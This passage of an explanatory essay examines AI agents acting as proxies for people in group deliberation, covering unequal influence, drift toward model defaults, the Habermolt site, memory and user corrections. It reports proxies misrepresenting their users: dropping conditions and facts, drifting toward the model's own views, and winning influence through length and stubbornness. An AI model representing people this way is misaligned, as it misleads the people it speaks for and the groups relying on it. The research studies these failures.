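Proxies had more influence when they wrote more, cooperated less, stated numbers or spoke later in the round. Of the five models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 did not differ significantly from one another. A proxy's influence did not depend on whether it built logical arguments or made simple appeals to emotion and identity.

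The Gemini version, with another 6,000 discussions, found the same pattern. These are its effect sizes:

| Change | Effect on similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten more words per message | +0.36 |
| One step less cooperative on a ten-step scale | +0.34 |
| Stating the person's percentages | +2.45 |
| Asking for exaggerated percentages | +2.12 |
| Speaking one place later | +0.44 |
| One step more analytical on a ten-step scale | −0.01 (not significant) |
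| Most influential Gemini model instead of the least | +1.28 |

These numbers are sizable compared with the six points by which a proxy, on average, moves the budget toward what its user wants. Suppose Ruth tells her proxy to write 100 words at a time, concede as little as possible and state her numbers. Dev's proxy writes five words at a time, cooperates as much as possible and gives no numbers. If the effects simply add up, taking part brings the budget about 10 points closer to what Ruth wants but only about 1.5 points closer to what Dev wants.

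Few people would choose instructions as extreme as these, so real gaps would usually be smaller. The results may also depend on the Policy Writer, since a different one might reward different behaviour. Gemini 3.6 Flash did all the drafting, with instructions to move at least one priority by ten points in most redrafts.

### Whether unequal influence is unfair

The advantage from stating numbers is easier to defend than some of the others, because numbers give the group information about what a person wants, and exaggerating them worked no better than honesty (in the main experiment, it worked significantly worse). But the interviewing proxies had instructions not to ask for percentages, so the advantage went to people who thought to offer them. A service could remove this advantage by asking everyone for percentages.

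The influence of length is harder to justify, because a longer argument can sway an agent even when it is wrong. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) tested agents on questions with right answers, where one agent decided after reading the others' arguments. Expanding a single opponent's wrong argument from one sentence to three paragraphs made the deciding agent less accurate on most tasks.

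*When Order Matters* (2026) distinguishes two possible reasons why speaking late is an advantage. A model may give more weight to whatever comes last in the text it receives. A late speaker can also respond to what the others have said, which changes the discussion. Rotating the speaking order would share both benefits among the speakers.

Some inequality of influence between models can be useful. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle et al., 2026) shows that a group of agents can do better than a single agent if the more competent ones have more influence. This is a good reason to let a better mathematician lead on a mathematics problem, but it doesn't justify giving Joan less say over a school budget because her proxy runs on a cheaper model.

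People who use AI often would probably be the first to learn which instructions work. Anthis and colleagues accept that someone with detailed, strong views may reasonably want a wordier or more stubborn proxy, but they warn that others could use the same settings to gain undue influence. In their study with real people, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about this. If everyone made their proxy stubborn, the advantage might disappear and leave only a worse discussion. The experiment can't show whether this would happen, because it varied each proxy's instructions separately.

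Unequal proxies may still be fairer than no proxies, since someone who is absent and unrepresented has no influence. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews a theoretical model in which artificial delegates vote on behalf of absent residents on how to spend public money. Influence was more equal with the delegates, and minorities got what they wanted more often. However, those delegates only voted, so none could gain an advantage through how much it wrote.

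### What 746 people thought of it

Anthis and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person tried three processes in random order:

| Process | Who produced the budget | Satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The person, four AI agents playing invented characters, and the Policy Writer | 7.6 |
| Proxies | The person's proxy, other AI agents, and the Policy Writer | 6.9 |
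| Single AI | The Policy Writer alone, using an interview with the person and four mock interviews | 6.1 |

In "direct discussion," one person typed to four AI agents, with no other humans taking part, and participants found some of the agents hard to keep up with. The result suggests that people would rather talk to machines themselves than have a machine do it for them, but it does not show how proxies compare with five residents talking in a room. Participants split evenly when asked to compare proxies with a discussion among humans, but none of them had tried a human discussion in the study.

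Proxies scored between the single AI and direct discussion on all three measures of satisfaction. The study's summary reports that they recovered 68% of the gap between the two, which matches the results of a questionnaire people filled in after each process. The same calculation gives 58% for the final comparison on the ten-point scale and 40% for ratings people gave while each process was running.

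Proxies and direct discussion both scored higher than the single AI on procedural justice, which means how fair and ethical people found the procedure. The two did not differ significantly. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.12 standard deviations, so direct discussion may have had a slight advantage but not a large one.

The processes also changed what participants wanted. Their own budgets moved by an average of 15.4 points in direct discussion and 13.9 points with proxies. People asked twice to divide 100% among four priorities would probably give somewhat different answers anyway, so the 1.5-point difference is more informative than either average. These participants also followed the proxies' discussion and rated it as it happened, which gave them a chance to change their minds that Callum would not have while at work.

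Participants whose proxies were told to be less cooperative liked using a proxy more, compared with speaking for themselves. One participant felt that their weaker advocate had been "steamrolled". Companies therefore have a reason to sell stubborn proxies, which get better results for their own side and which customers seem to prefer.

### Drift toward the model

A stubborn proxy at least argues for the person it represents. The opposite failure is *drift toward the model*, in which a proxy's stated position moves away from that person's views and toward the language model's default output.

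The classic demonstration is *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024), in which a language model played Republicans and Democrats debating gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third agent was told only that it was an American, so its answers showed the model's default. After each round, every agent rated how serious the problem was from 0 to 10.

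The default agent hardly moved, while the partisan agents moved toward it. On three of the four topics the default was closer to the Democrats, so the Republicans moved the most. The partisans still moved toward the default's position when the researchers removed the default agent, and when Republicans talked only to other Republicans. People tend to do the reverse; in a British experiment that Taubenfeld and colleagues cite, groups of like-minded party supporters became more polarised.

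To check that the model was the cause, the researchers fine-tuned it on answers written from a Republican viewpoint. The agents kept their original descriptions, but their positions shifted to match the model's new default.

These 2024 experiments used models that are now very old, but later studies have found related problems. *DEBATE* (2025) compared simulated discussions with real ones among groups of four people. In a check on 39 groups, the average distance between members' private opinions hardly changed among humans (+0.02) but shrank considerably among the agents playing them (−0.44). *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents opposing positions on ethical dilemmas and news topics. After three rounds, the group's majority agreed with the model's own direct answer in 59% to 76% of cases. Because these were yes-or-no questions, chance alone would produce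 agreement about half the time, and some of the remaining agreement could come from good evidence that persuaded both the group and the model.

Wan and colleagues also tracked the facts that each agent started with. On news topics, GPT-4.1 agents lost 68% of the important facts during three rounds of discussion, but only 19% over three rounds in which they didn't hear from one another. So a proxy could keep Marek's vote but lose his point about civics lessons.

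A model's initial lean does not always predict where a group will end up. In *Physics of Agents* (2026), 30% of GPT-4o mini groups started on the right of the political scale and 37% were there after eight rounds, a shift away from the model's initial lean. A developer who checks a model's opinions one question at a time could miss this shift.

### Drift with and without discussion

A proxy may change its position during a debate for reasons unrelated to the other proxies. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions on which the copies disagreed. When the researchers asked each copy to reconsider without showing it the others' answers, 37% of answers changed. Where the answer stayed the same, copies switched to another copy's answer 29% of the time after seeing what the others had chosen. Without the first test,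 the researchers would have mistaken changes that would have happened anyway for group influence.

*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026) had AI agents debate subsidies for electric vehicles, an issue that, like most political ones, has no right answer. In each experiment, ten agents running on the same model exchanged arguments for 20 rounds. After every round, they answered six questions that placed them on a scale from −1 (against subsidies) to +1 (in favour). In a control version, the agents answered the questions 20 times without reading or writing any arguments.

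The researchers first used characters with a starting view but no strong commitment to it, and measured the spread of opinions as a standard deviation. With Claude Opus 5, the spread fell from 0.47 to 0.16 with discussion and to 0.14 without it, so discussion does not appear to have caused the agreement. GPT-4.1 agents moved further apart without discussion, to 0.60, but discussion brought them together, to 0.34. Across the six models, the spread after discussion ranged from 0.08 to 0.36.

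They then gave five of the models characters with strong convictions, such as a climate scientist who sees subsidies as a moral necessity. The table shows how far the average agent moved on the scale.

| Model | Movement with discussion | Movement without | Difference | Still on their original side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.16 | 0.19 | −0.03 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 100% |
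| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 60% |

Without discussion, every agent in all five models stayed on its original side, so discussion caused the abandoned positions in the last column. About half of Claude Opus 5's total movement, however, would have happened without it.

The contrast between the two kinds of character is worrying for proxies, because a proxy might stop representing a person's firm views during the debate, and could lose mild or mixed views, like Callum's, before any other proxy has made an argument. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) found an extreme version of this, with agents sometimes failing to adopt their assigned opinions even before the discussion started.

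Newer models did not drift less, and GPT-4.1, the oldest of the five, held its committed positions best. However, some of its pro-subsidy proxies became more extreme, which also misrepresents people. The models ranked similarly on a second issue, a four-day working week, but both issues are economic and each experiment was repeated only three to five times.

Claude Opus 5 gave up its positions most readily here but had the most influence in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues. These results are compatible because the first measures whether an agent keeps its own position, while the second measures what the Policy Writer puts in the final budget. The groups also differed, since one experiment used ten copies of the same model and the other used five different models. A proxy might win concessions in the draft while its stated position softens. Joan therefore can't determine from any single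 test which model would represent her best.

### Why some models hardly move

One recent experiment seems to contradict all this. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), groups of two or three models debated 50 political and social questions and ended with the answer they started with in 92% to 97% of cases.

Each model in that experiment argued for its own answer rather than on behalf of a person, so it had no assigned position to lose. The two sets of results are consistent if models tend to keep their own default views but easily give up views they present for someone else. A proxy should instead keep to the views of the person it represents, even when they differ from its own defaults.

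Qian also found that models' stated agreement depended heavily on tone. Models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies when instructed to look for common ground, but in only 10% to 19% when instructed to challenge the other side. Their answers changed far less. A Policy Writer reads only the messages, so a friendly proxy that says "good point" to everyone could lose money for its person even if its view hasn't changed. This may help explain why cooperative proxies had less influence.

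Social cues can also change agents' positions. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026), agents using most models stayed on opposite sides for all five turns of a debate. When the researchers added information about the agents' relationship, agents using several of the models almost always switched sides.

### Ways to limit drift and unequal influence

Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each proxy a speaking budget of, for example, ten turns to use whenever it chooses. Nobody has tested this. Proxies would no longer get a late place by luck, but they might all save their turns for the end, and a proxy could still write more per turn unless the budget counted words. Averaging the proxies' proposed budgets, instead of having a Policy Writer interpret the discussion, would make length and tone irrelevant. But it would also reward exaggeration, which did not help proxies in the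 experiments.

The most direct protection against drift is to anchor a proxy to its person's own words. The proxies in the study by Anthis and colleagues already received the full interview every time they wrote a message. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) provides some evidence on a simpler anchor, the person's answers to an earlier survey. It compared AI agents with a real panel that had deliberated on whether to resume building the Shin-Kori nuclear reactors in South Korea. Depending on the model, 29% to 89% of the agents initially wanted to resume, compared with 57% of the real panel. Giving each agent its person's survey answers brought the final results closer to the panel's, mostly because the agents took the side they were told. Still, no model reproduced the panel's final result.

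An anchor like this restores a yes-or-no answer but not the reasons behind it. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues' results also suggest that it works better against drift that happens without discussion than against pressure from other agents, since their committed characters changed sides only during discussion.

Researchers have tried several other methods:

- *Instructions to be stubborn.* Wan and colleagues found that these kept opinions more varied but did little to stop agents losing facts.
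- *Fine-tuning.* The agents that Taubenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned held a chosen viewpoint throughout a debate, but stronger training tended to make the model worse at general tasks. It also taught a party's viewpoint, not one person's.
- *Self-review.* Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, asked small models to reread their reasoning and check it against their assigned values. In ten runs, none changed its vote.
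- *Different models for different viewpoints.* Sela had seven agents with assigned values, such as security or simplicity, rank three options for housing policy. When each used a different model instead of the same one, a measure of how strongly their first choices clustered fell from 46% to 23%.

In a second scenario, on child welfare, three of Sela's seven agents behaved quite differently from one another, even though they had the same assigned value, security, because they ran on different models. That is encouraging for simulations that need variety but bad for proxies. If Joan and Marek held identical views, their proxies could disagree because of the models they ran on. The models would probably also differ in influence, as Anthis and colleagues found.

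One possible correction is to give more weight to agents that reason faithfully from their values. Sela tried this by having a stronger model score each agent's reasoning. The weighting reduced clustering on child welfare. On housing it slightly increased clustering, because the best reasoners happened to favour the same option. If proxies for real people were weighted this way, someone with a poor proxy would be badly represented and would also lose part of their vote.

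Comparing each proxy with a copy that sits out the discussion would be more useful. If both move away from what the person said in the interview, the model is drifting regardless of the discussion. If only the participating proxy moves, the service could show the person the message that came just before the change and ask whether they find it convincing.

### Reporting disagreement

Much of the pressure on proxies comes from the requirement to produce one shared text. KITA AI, a system from the United Nations University and its partners, does not require one. In *KITA AI*, Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) treat a failure to agree as a result worth reporting.

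The system lists people whom a policy would affect and creates an AI agent for each, with a demographic description and a set of values. The agents then debate by formal rules. An objection must quote the argument it attacks, and if nobody answers it, the attacked side concedes the point. The software records the arguments as a graph that shows which ones conflict, and a proposal counts as agreed only if no conflict remains. Finally, the system reports the likely consequences of each position, assessed under several value systems or against indicators such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

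A report like this for the five residents might show that three want votes at 16 and two do not, that Marek's objection depends on civics teaching, and that nobody has answered Joan's point about parents. On Low and colleagues' Habermolt site, such reports could make it easier to notice when proxies for different people sound alike.

The agents in KITA AI represent types of people, not individuals, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that its output is not a consultation with the public. The agents also keep the biases of the underlying models, so the debate can miss a disagreement if the system never creates an agent to express it. If the debating rules count unanswered objections as conceded, a proxy that raises twenty of them could also win points just because the others run out of turns.

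## How a standing proxy acts and is corrected

The proxies in Anthis and colleagues' study were finished when their discussion ended. A standing proxy keeps joining discussions, so one mistake in an interview can be repeated in many of them. Habermolt is the main public example of a site with standing proxies. By May 2026, when Low and colleagues reported on it, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions collected in 140 discussions.

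### From an interview to a weekly email

Suppose Callum signs up. His agent chats with him, under instructions to keep its messages short, ask one question at a time and avoid interrogating him. When he says something that seems to reveal his values, the agent can add it to its memory, a plain text document that he can read and edit. The agent uses the same document in every discussion. In this case, it records that Callum supports votes at 16 but leaves out that he would start with council elections.

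The agent's questions have a lot of influence at this stage. Joseph Low and Oscar Duys, who built the site, give an example in the Cooperative AI Foundation's July 2026 retrospective, *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*. In a discussion about banning social media for under-15s, a parent leans toward a ban if the agent asks about children's mental health online, but against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

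The agent also chooses what to write down. ChatGPT's memory works in a similar way. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 users. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the entries without a detectable request from the user, and 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what the user had said. Callum's note would also count as grounded, because what it says is true, even though it is incomplete.

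Callum sets how often his agent looks for new discussions. On each scheduled run, which Low and colleagues call a "heartbeat", the agent goes through the open discussions and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient, even if Callum doesn't know they exist. He can also send the agent to a particular discussion, in which case it first interviews him about the topic.

The agent then writes an opinion of two to four sentences. It must put Callum's position first and his strongest reason second, and never hedge or present both sides. If the memory gives no clear signal, the agent should say that it has no clear position. These rules guard against bland, balanced answers, but they suit Ruth better than Callum, whose view is conditional.

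Next, the agent reads everyone's opinions and can propose a group statement if it thinks an important position is missing. Every agent ranks all the statements, and the Schulze method picks the winner.

Once a week, a language model compares each action that Callum hasn't reviewed with the agent's memory of him and scores the risk that the action misrepresents him. He gets an email about the riskiest one, with a link to a page where he can edit the text, withdraw it or ask the agent to rewrite it. This check can catch an agent that strays from its memory, but it is much less useful when the memory is incomplete or out of date. An opinion in favour of votes at 16 in all elections would probably get a low score because it fits Callum's note, and so would an opinion based on a view he has since abandoned.

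### How the result stays current

Agents can join a Habermolt discussion at any time. It has no rounds and stays open unless its creator closes it. Every new statement is therefore missing from the rankings of agents that have already voted. The site puts the statement in the middle of each of those rankings, then works out the winner again. Low and colleagues call this "lazy consensus".

Say all five residents have sent agents, which have ranked four statements: A, B and C from the earlier example, and D, which keeps the voting age at 18 and changes nothing else. Callum's agent put A first, and A was winning. Callum happened to look at the site, saw the mistake and moved B above A, which made B the winner. Joan's agent then proposed E, which is B with the review set for 2030 instead of "later".

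| Agent for | Ranking of four | E in its default place | After two agents reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | A, B, C, D | A, B, **E**, C, D | A, B, **E**, C, D |
| Dev | A, B, C, D | A, B, **E**, C, D | A, B, **E**, C, D |
| Callum | B, A, C, D | B, A, **E**, C, D | **E**, B, A, C, D |
| Joan | C, D, B, A | C, D, **E**, B, A | C, D, **E**, B, A |
| Marek | C, B, D, A | C, B, **E**, D, A | C, **E**, B, D, A |
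| Winner | B | B | E |

B beats E four to one while E is in its default place. On their next scheduled runs, the agents for Callum and Marek detect the date and move E above B. E now beats B, A and C three to two and D four to one, so it becomes the group statement.

Low and colleagues describe the middle as an unbiased starting position that agents can adjust later. The result stays current only if agents make those adjustments, but Low and colleagues found exactly one ranking per agent in each discussion. If that means agents didn't go back to rank late statements properly, E would have stayed where the site put it and B would still be the winner.

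The default can also disadvantage compromises. It places a new statement in the middle of every agent's ranking, so the new statement beats any statement that most agents rank in their lower half. A compromise can win even when most agents rank it third out of four, but it would then lose to a new statement that no agent had evaluated.

Low and Duys also acknowledge in the Cooperative AI Foundation retrospective that one person could send several agents. If Ruth sent a second agent, B's original win over A would become a three-three tie.

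### Opinions written while the user is away

Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in a discussion were, to see how much they reflected each individual person. They compared text embeddings of the opinions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common.

| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
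|---|---|---|
| From memory, on Habermolt | 0.745 | 766 |
| On a user's own system, connected to the site | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Low and colleagues point out that all but about one of those agents had a substantial memory of their user, but their threshold for "substantial" was 200 characters, or two to three sentences.

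A similarity score of 0.745 is by itself weak evidence that the agents were repeating one another, because answers to the same question tend to share a topic, vocabulary and format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between language models' answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt. Habermolt's figures may come from a different embedding model, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

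The gap between 0.745 and 0.649 is more informative. It fits the idea that agents fall back on the model's own view when their memory doesn't cover the topic. But only 33 opinions followed an interview, and users chose whether to have one. Those who did may have had more unusual views or chosen more divisive topics. Low and colleagues argue that differences between the users could not explain such a gap alone, which seems too confident without random assignment. They accept that variety is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, since people who agree should have similar opinions. A better test would have the agent write one opinion from memory and another after interviewing the same person, then ask that person which is closer to what they think.

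Agents with longer memories wrote opinions that were very slightly more alike, not more distinctive. Across 772 opinions written from memory, the correlation between memory length and similarity to other opinions was +0.15. People with long memories on the site may be a less varied group. The result also fits the finding from research on digital twins that relevant answers help more than a long record.

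Low and colleagues think the sameness is a general property of language models, because agents on users' own systems were just as alike even though they presumably ran on a wider range of models. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) also found that different models often give strikingly similar answers to open questions. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute how much that evidence establishes, and found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. In an experiment on Habermolt, agents told to build a group statement around their own person's main concern produced sets of statements two to three times as diverse as those produced with the site's usual prompt. At least some of the sameness therefore looks fixable without a new model.

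### Statements that represent people and statements they can use

On Habermolt the same agents write the statements and vote on them, so an agent may write what will win instead of what its person believes. To find out whether this matters, Low and colleagues compared the site's method with nine others on ten real discussions. In three of the alternatives, a single model read all the opinions and wrote one statement. A fourth kept the site's rankings but combined them with a Bradley-Terry model. The other five used new sets of statements, written either by one model or by simulated agents working from their own opinions.

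Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the results. For representativeness, a judge read each agent's memory and opinion, then chose between a method's statement and a baseline that a single model wrote. Low and colleagues counted a choice only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two texts. For actionability, the judge gave a score from 1 (a general principle) to 5 (text that reads like a law).

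| Method | Preferred to baseline: GPT | Preferred to baseline: Claude | Actionability: GPT | Actionability: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model (the baseline) | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Single model, told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Single model, told to take a strong position | 42% | 71% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Habermolt's own method | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Habermolt's rankings, Bradley-Terry count | 57% | 88% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
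| The other five methods | 13–24% | 11–42% | 1.8–2.3 | 1.2–1.8 |

Both judges rated Habermolt's method the most representative, so letting agents write the statements doesn't seem to have done the harm that Low and colleagues expected. Both rated the single model that was instructed to be specific as the most actionable. Low and colleagues conclude that representativeness and actionability trade off, because naming an institution or a deadline gives someone a reason to object.

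The size of the trade-off depends almost entirely on which model judges the statements. With GPT as the judge, the specific statements lost to the baseline about three times out of four. With Claude, they won 87% of the time, only six points behind Habermolt's method, and were rated nearly twice as actionable. Anyone who trusted the Claude scores could reasonably replace the system of statements and rankings with one well-written prompt. The study's main chart averages the two judges, which hides this disagreement.

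No users rated the statements, so nobody can say which judge was more accurate. The judges also relied on memories and opinions that the agents had written, so they would count a statement that matched Callum's incomplete note as representing him.

The judges agree that Habermolt's winning statements are vague. The winners averaged 2.2 and 1.5, where a score of 2 means that a statement gives a direction but no specifics. This happened even though the agents were instructed to rank vague statements low. In the Cooperative AI Foundation retrospective, Low and Duys compare the process to a popularity contest that produces bland text nobody objects to. They considered having a model rewrite the winner with more detail. The agents would then need to rank the rewritten statement, since Joan might accept a review in 2030 but not in 2045.

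### What happens to a correction

Low and colleagues looked at 15 requests in which users told their agents what was wrong with an opinion. The requests made up 12 exchanges. Users saved a new version in nine of these and gave up in the other three. About half of the requests followed a one-off email about opinions the researchers had picked out as risky, so the requests are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes agents make than of how common mistakes are.

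Some users softened overly strong claims, for example by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others restored part of their view that the agent had left out, such as support for open-source models alongside proprietary ones. One would expect these errors from agents instructed never to hedge, and Callum's missing condition is another example. Users also complained about jargon, including one who couldn't understand the agent's wording of their own opinion.

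The rewrites didn't always help. One user objected that central planning had failed in the USSR. The agent conceded the historical point but still concluded in favour of world government, and the user left. In two of the nine successful exchanges, users added substantial text by hand.

In a 22-day record of 48 actions by 13 users, most corrections also updated the agent's memory. The agent's later opinions would then draw on the corrected memory, but its earlier ones stay as they were. If Callum's agent has already joined discussions about the voting age for mayors and for referendums, he has to find and fix each opinion himself. Low and colleagues note that this burden grows with the agent's activity, so it is greatest for the people who use their proxies most.

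Correcting old opinions automatically would be risky, because the site cannot distinguish a user who is fixing an agent's error from one who has changed their mind. If the agent misunderstood Callum in March, everything it has written about the voting age since then is suspect. If he changed his mind in June, the opinion it wrote in April was accurate at the time. An open discussion needs his current view in both cases, but a decision that a group made in May is in doubt only if the agent misunderstood him.

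Low and colleagues suggest asking users which it is. That would be an easy improvement, although people may not always know. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in the UK help build agents that represented their views on home energy. One participant opposed automated control of appliances. After reading the agent's answer, he decided that his real objection was to control by a third party. He might have discovered what he had thought all along, or the agent might have given him a new opinion.

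A better memory would make corrections easier to apply. Habermolt's memory is a single block of text, with no record of which sentence led to which opinion. Low and colleagues want separate entries that users can edit one at a time and trace to the opinions they influenced. *Reglos* (2026) describes a memory with some of these features. It stores each fact with a link to its source messages, the period when it was true and the time when the system recorded it. When someone changes their mind, the system marks the old fact as no longer true but keeps it in the record. A proxy with such a memory could distinguish a view the user once held, such as "supported votes at 16 until June", from a note that was never true. It would still need links from each fact to the opinions that used it.

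### Why so few people revise

Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through a Habermolt agent, only eight had ever revised one. Low and colleagues also found that 82% of the opinions had never changed. Agents can update opinions on their scheduled runs, so they probably made many of the changes to the other 18%.

User satisfaction is the most favourable explanation, and some users surely were satisfied, but satisfaction is poor evidence of accuracy. In Fell's study, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. Yet when people and agents answered new questions separately, agreement between their answers ranged from nearly complete to almost none. The agents were more alike than the people, more likely to give strong answers, and never chose "neither". On a proposal to slow down electric car charging when renewable power is scarce, whenever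 a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent was in favour and the person against. No participant could have noticed this pattern, because each saw only their own agent. The sample is tiny, but these people had spent up to an hour testing and improving their agents, which is more scrutiny than most Habermolt users are likely to have given theirs.

People may also accept a representative who often disagrees with them. Germany's Pirate Party let members delegate their votes to other members on a platform called LiquidFeedback and take them back at any time. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) found that, before delegating, members had voted the same way as their future delegates 61% of the time, compared with 51% for random pairs. Members may have trusted a delegate's judgement more than their own. That is a weaker reason to accept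 disagreement on Habermolt, where the agent is supposed to state its user's opinion.

Inattention seems more likely to be the main cause. The closest parallel is Cardano, a cryptocurrency network whose members can assign their voting power to a representative. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (2026) reports that 94% of them never switched representatives, even when theirs became inactive or no longer shared their views. Low and Duys write in the Cooperative AI Foundation retrospective that nobody bothers to check an agent if the outcome won't change anything. They had designed revision as an afterthought but came to see it as the most important part.

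Effort also matters. Users gave up in a quarter of the exchanges about corrections, even though they had been motivated enough to start. Others may have opened the weekly email, seen a paragraph of expert prose and closed it.

People can hand work to an agent and still keep track of it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They also interrupted it more often, at around 9% of steps compared with 5%. But programmers usually need the code to work and can see what the agent is doing, while a standing proxy acts when its user is somewhere else.

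Low and colleagues could separate these explanations by paying a sample of users to check some of their agents' opinions and mark each one as right, wrong when written, or out of date. If nearly all were right, the lack of revisions would suggest that the opinions needed little correction. If many were wrong, giving half of the users a one-click way to correct them would show how much the effort involved had kept users from making revisions. They would need to choose the opinions at random, because the weekly email and the one-off reminder both singled out those most likely to be wrong.

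## Whether proxies keep up when people change their minds

Suppose Callum's proxy votes for draft A, and Callum would have voted for draft B if he had been in the room. Any of four things could have happened:

- *The proxy was wrong from the start.* Callum already preferred B at his interview, and the proxy's note left that out.
- *Callum answers inconsistently.* He has only a slight preference and might choose either draft, depending on the day.
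- *His view changed afterwards.* He preferred A at the interview, then read a news story about council elections and came round to B.
- *The discussion would have changed his view.* He still prefers A today, but Marek's point about schools would have persuaded him.

The group gets the same wrong vote whatever the cause, but a fix for one cause can do harm when the cause is different. For example, a proxy that always adopts Callum's latest answer keeps up when he really changes his mind, but if he answers inconsistently, its position changes every time his answer does.

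### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | Evidence for it | What the proxy should do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong from the start | Callum rejects the note a few days after the interview, having learned nothing new | Correct the note and review everything based on it |
| Inconsistent answers | His answers go back and forth when someone repeats the question | Record a weak preference, and abstain or rank the drafts as tied |
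| Changed afterwards | His answers match the note at first, then differ and stay different | Use the new view from then on and leave the old record alone |
| Would have changed in the discussion | Similar people who joined changed their minds more than similar people who stayed away | Bring him the arguments before voting, or tell the group he hasn't heard them |

A proxy's initial errors are easy to mistake for a change in the person's views. In 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, digital twins' answers correlated only 0.20 with the answers of the people they modeled. A mismatch a year after the interview is therefore weak evidence that the person changed their mind, unless someone also tested the proxy in the first week.

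*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a sense of how much error comes from the model and how much from the person. Participants talked to four chatbots, then rated and ranked them. The chatbot a participant rated highest was also the one they ranked first only 68.8% of the time, even though they made both judgements in the same session. When GPT-4o read the same conversations and played each participant, it picked that person's favourite 40.1% of the time, against 25% for guessing. No model could fairly be expected to do much better than 69%, but GPT-4o fell well short of that.

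Separating inconsistency from lasting change takes repeated questions at different intervals. Say people give their real answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and slip the other 10%. Two answers from the same person then match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), whether they are a week or a year apart, provided nobody's real view changes. If answers a week apart match 82% of the time but answers a year apart match only 70%, some real views have changed. Someone whose view has reversed gives matching answers only 18% of the time, so the share $c$ who changed satisfies

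$$0.82(1-c) + 0.18c = 0.70$$

which makes $c$ about 19%. A researcher who had only the yearly figure might have put the share at 30%.

The effect of a missed discussion is harder to measure, because no survey of Callum can show how the discussion would have affected his views. Researchers can, however, estimate the effect for groups by choosing at random who joins.

### How long a recorded view lasts

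Political scientists have argued about the stability of opinions since 1964, when Philip Converse compared the answers the same Americans gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a question about the government's role in housing and electric power, answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views and the rest answered more or less at random. In 2020 Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey applied a similar test to a wide range of questions in the General Social Survey. Most of the changes in answers they found were temporary or due to measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more likely among younger people and on high-profile public issues.

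This is fairly good for proxies, because if people mostly fluctuate around a settled position, an old interview stays useful, and several old answers together may be a better guide than the latest one. It is less reassuring for group deliberation, since groups are most likely to discuss high-profile public issues.

Kirk and colleagues' study comes closest to testing whether the material a proxy might store stays accurate over time. In November 2023, participants wrote a few sentences about how they wanted AI systems to behave. In September 2025, the researchers showed 530 of them their old statements, and 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that the statement still reflected their preferences, even though the share using AI daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%. When the researchers sorted the statements by theme, only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising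 from 42.2% to 49.8%.

The 92% is probably too high as a measure of stability, because people saw their old answer before judging it, and agreeing with it was easier than admitting to a change. People sometimes even defend answers they never gave. In a 2012 Swedish experiment, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a questionnaire that secretly reversed some of people's answers to moral questions. Of the participants, 69% failed to notice at least one of two reversals, and many argued for the opposite of what they had said moments earlier.

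Kirk and colleagues also let participants edit their statements, and 46.8% did. At least 39% of participants must therefore have both endorsed the old text and changed it. The edits were small, averaging 121 characters, but small edits can matter. Callum's proxy voted for the wrong draft because a 38-character phrase, "but only in council elections at first", had been left out.

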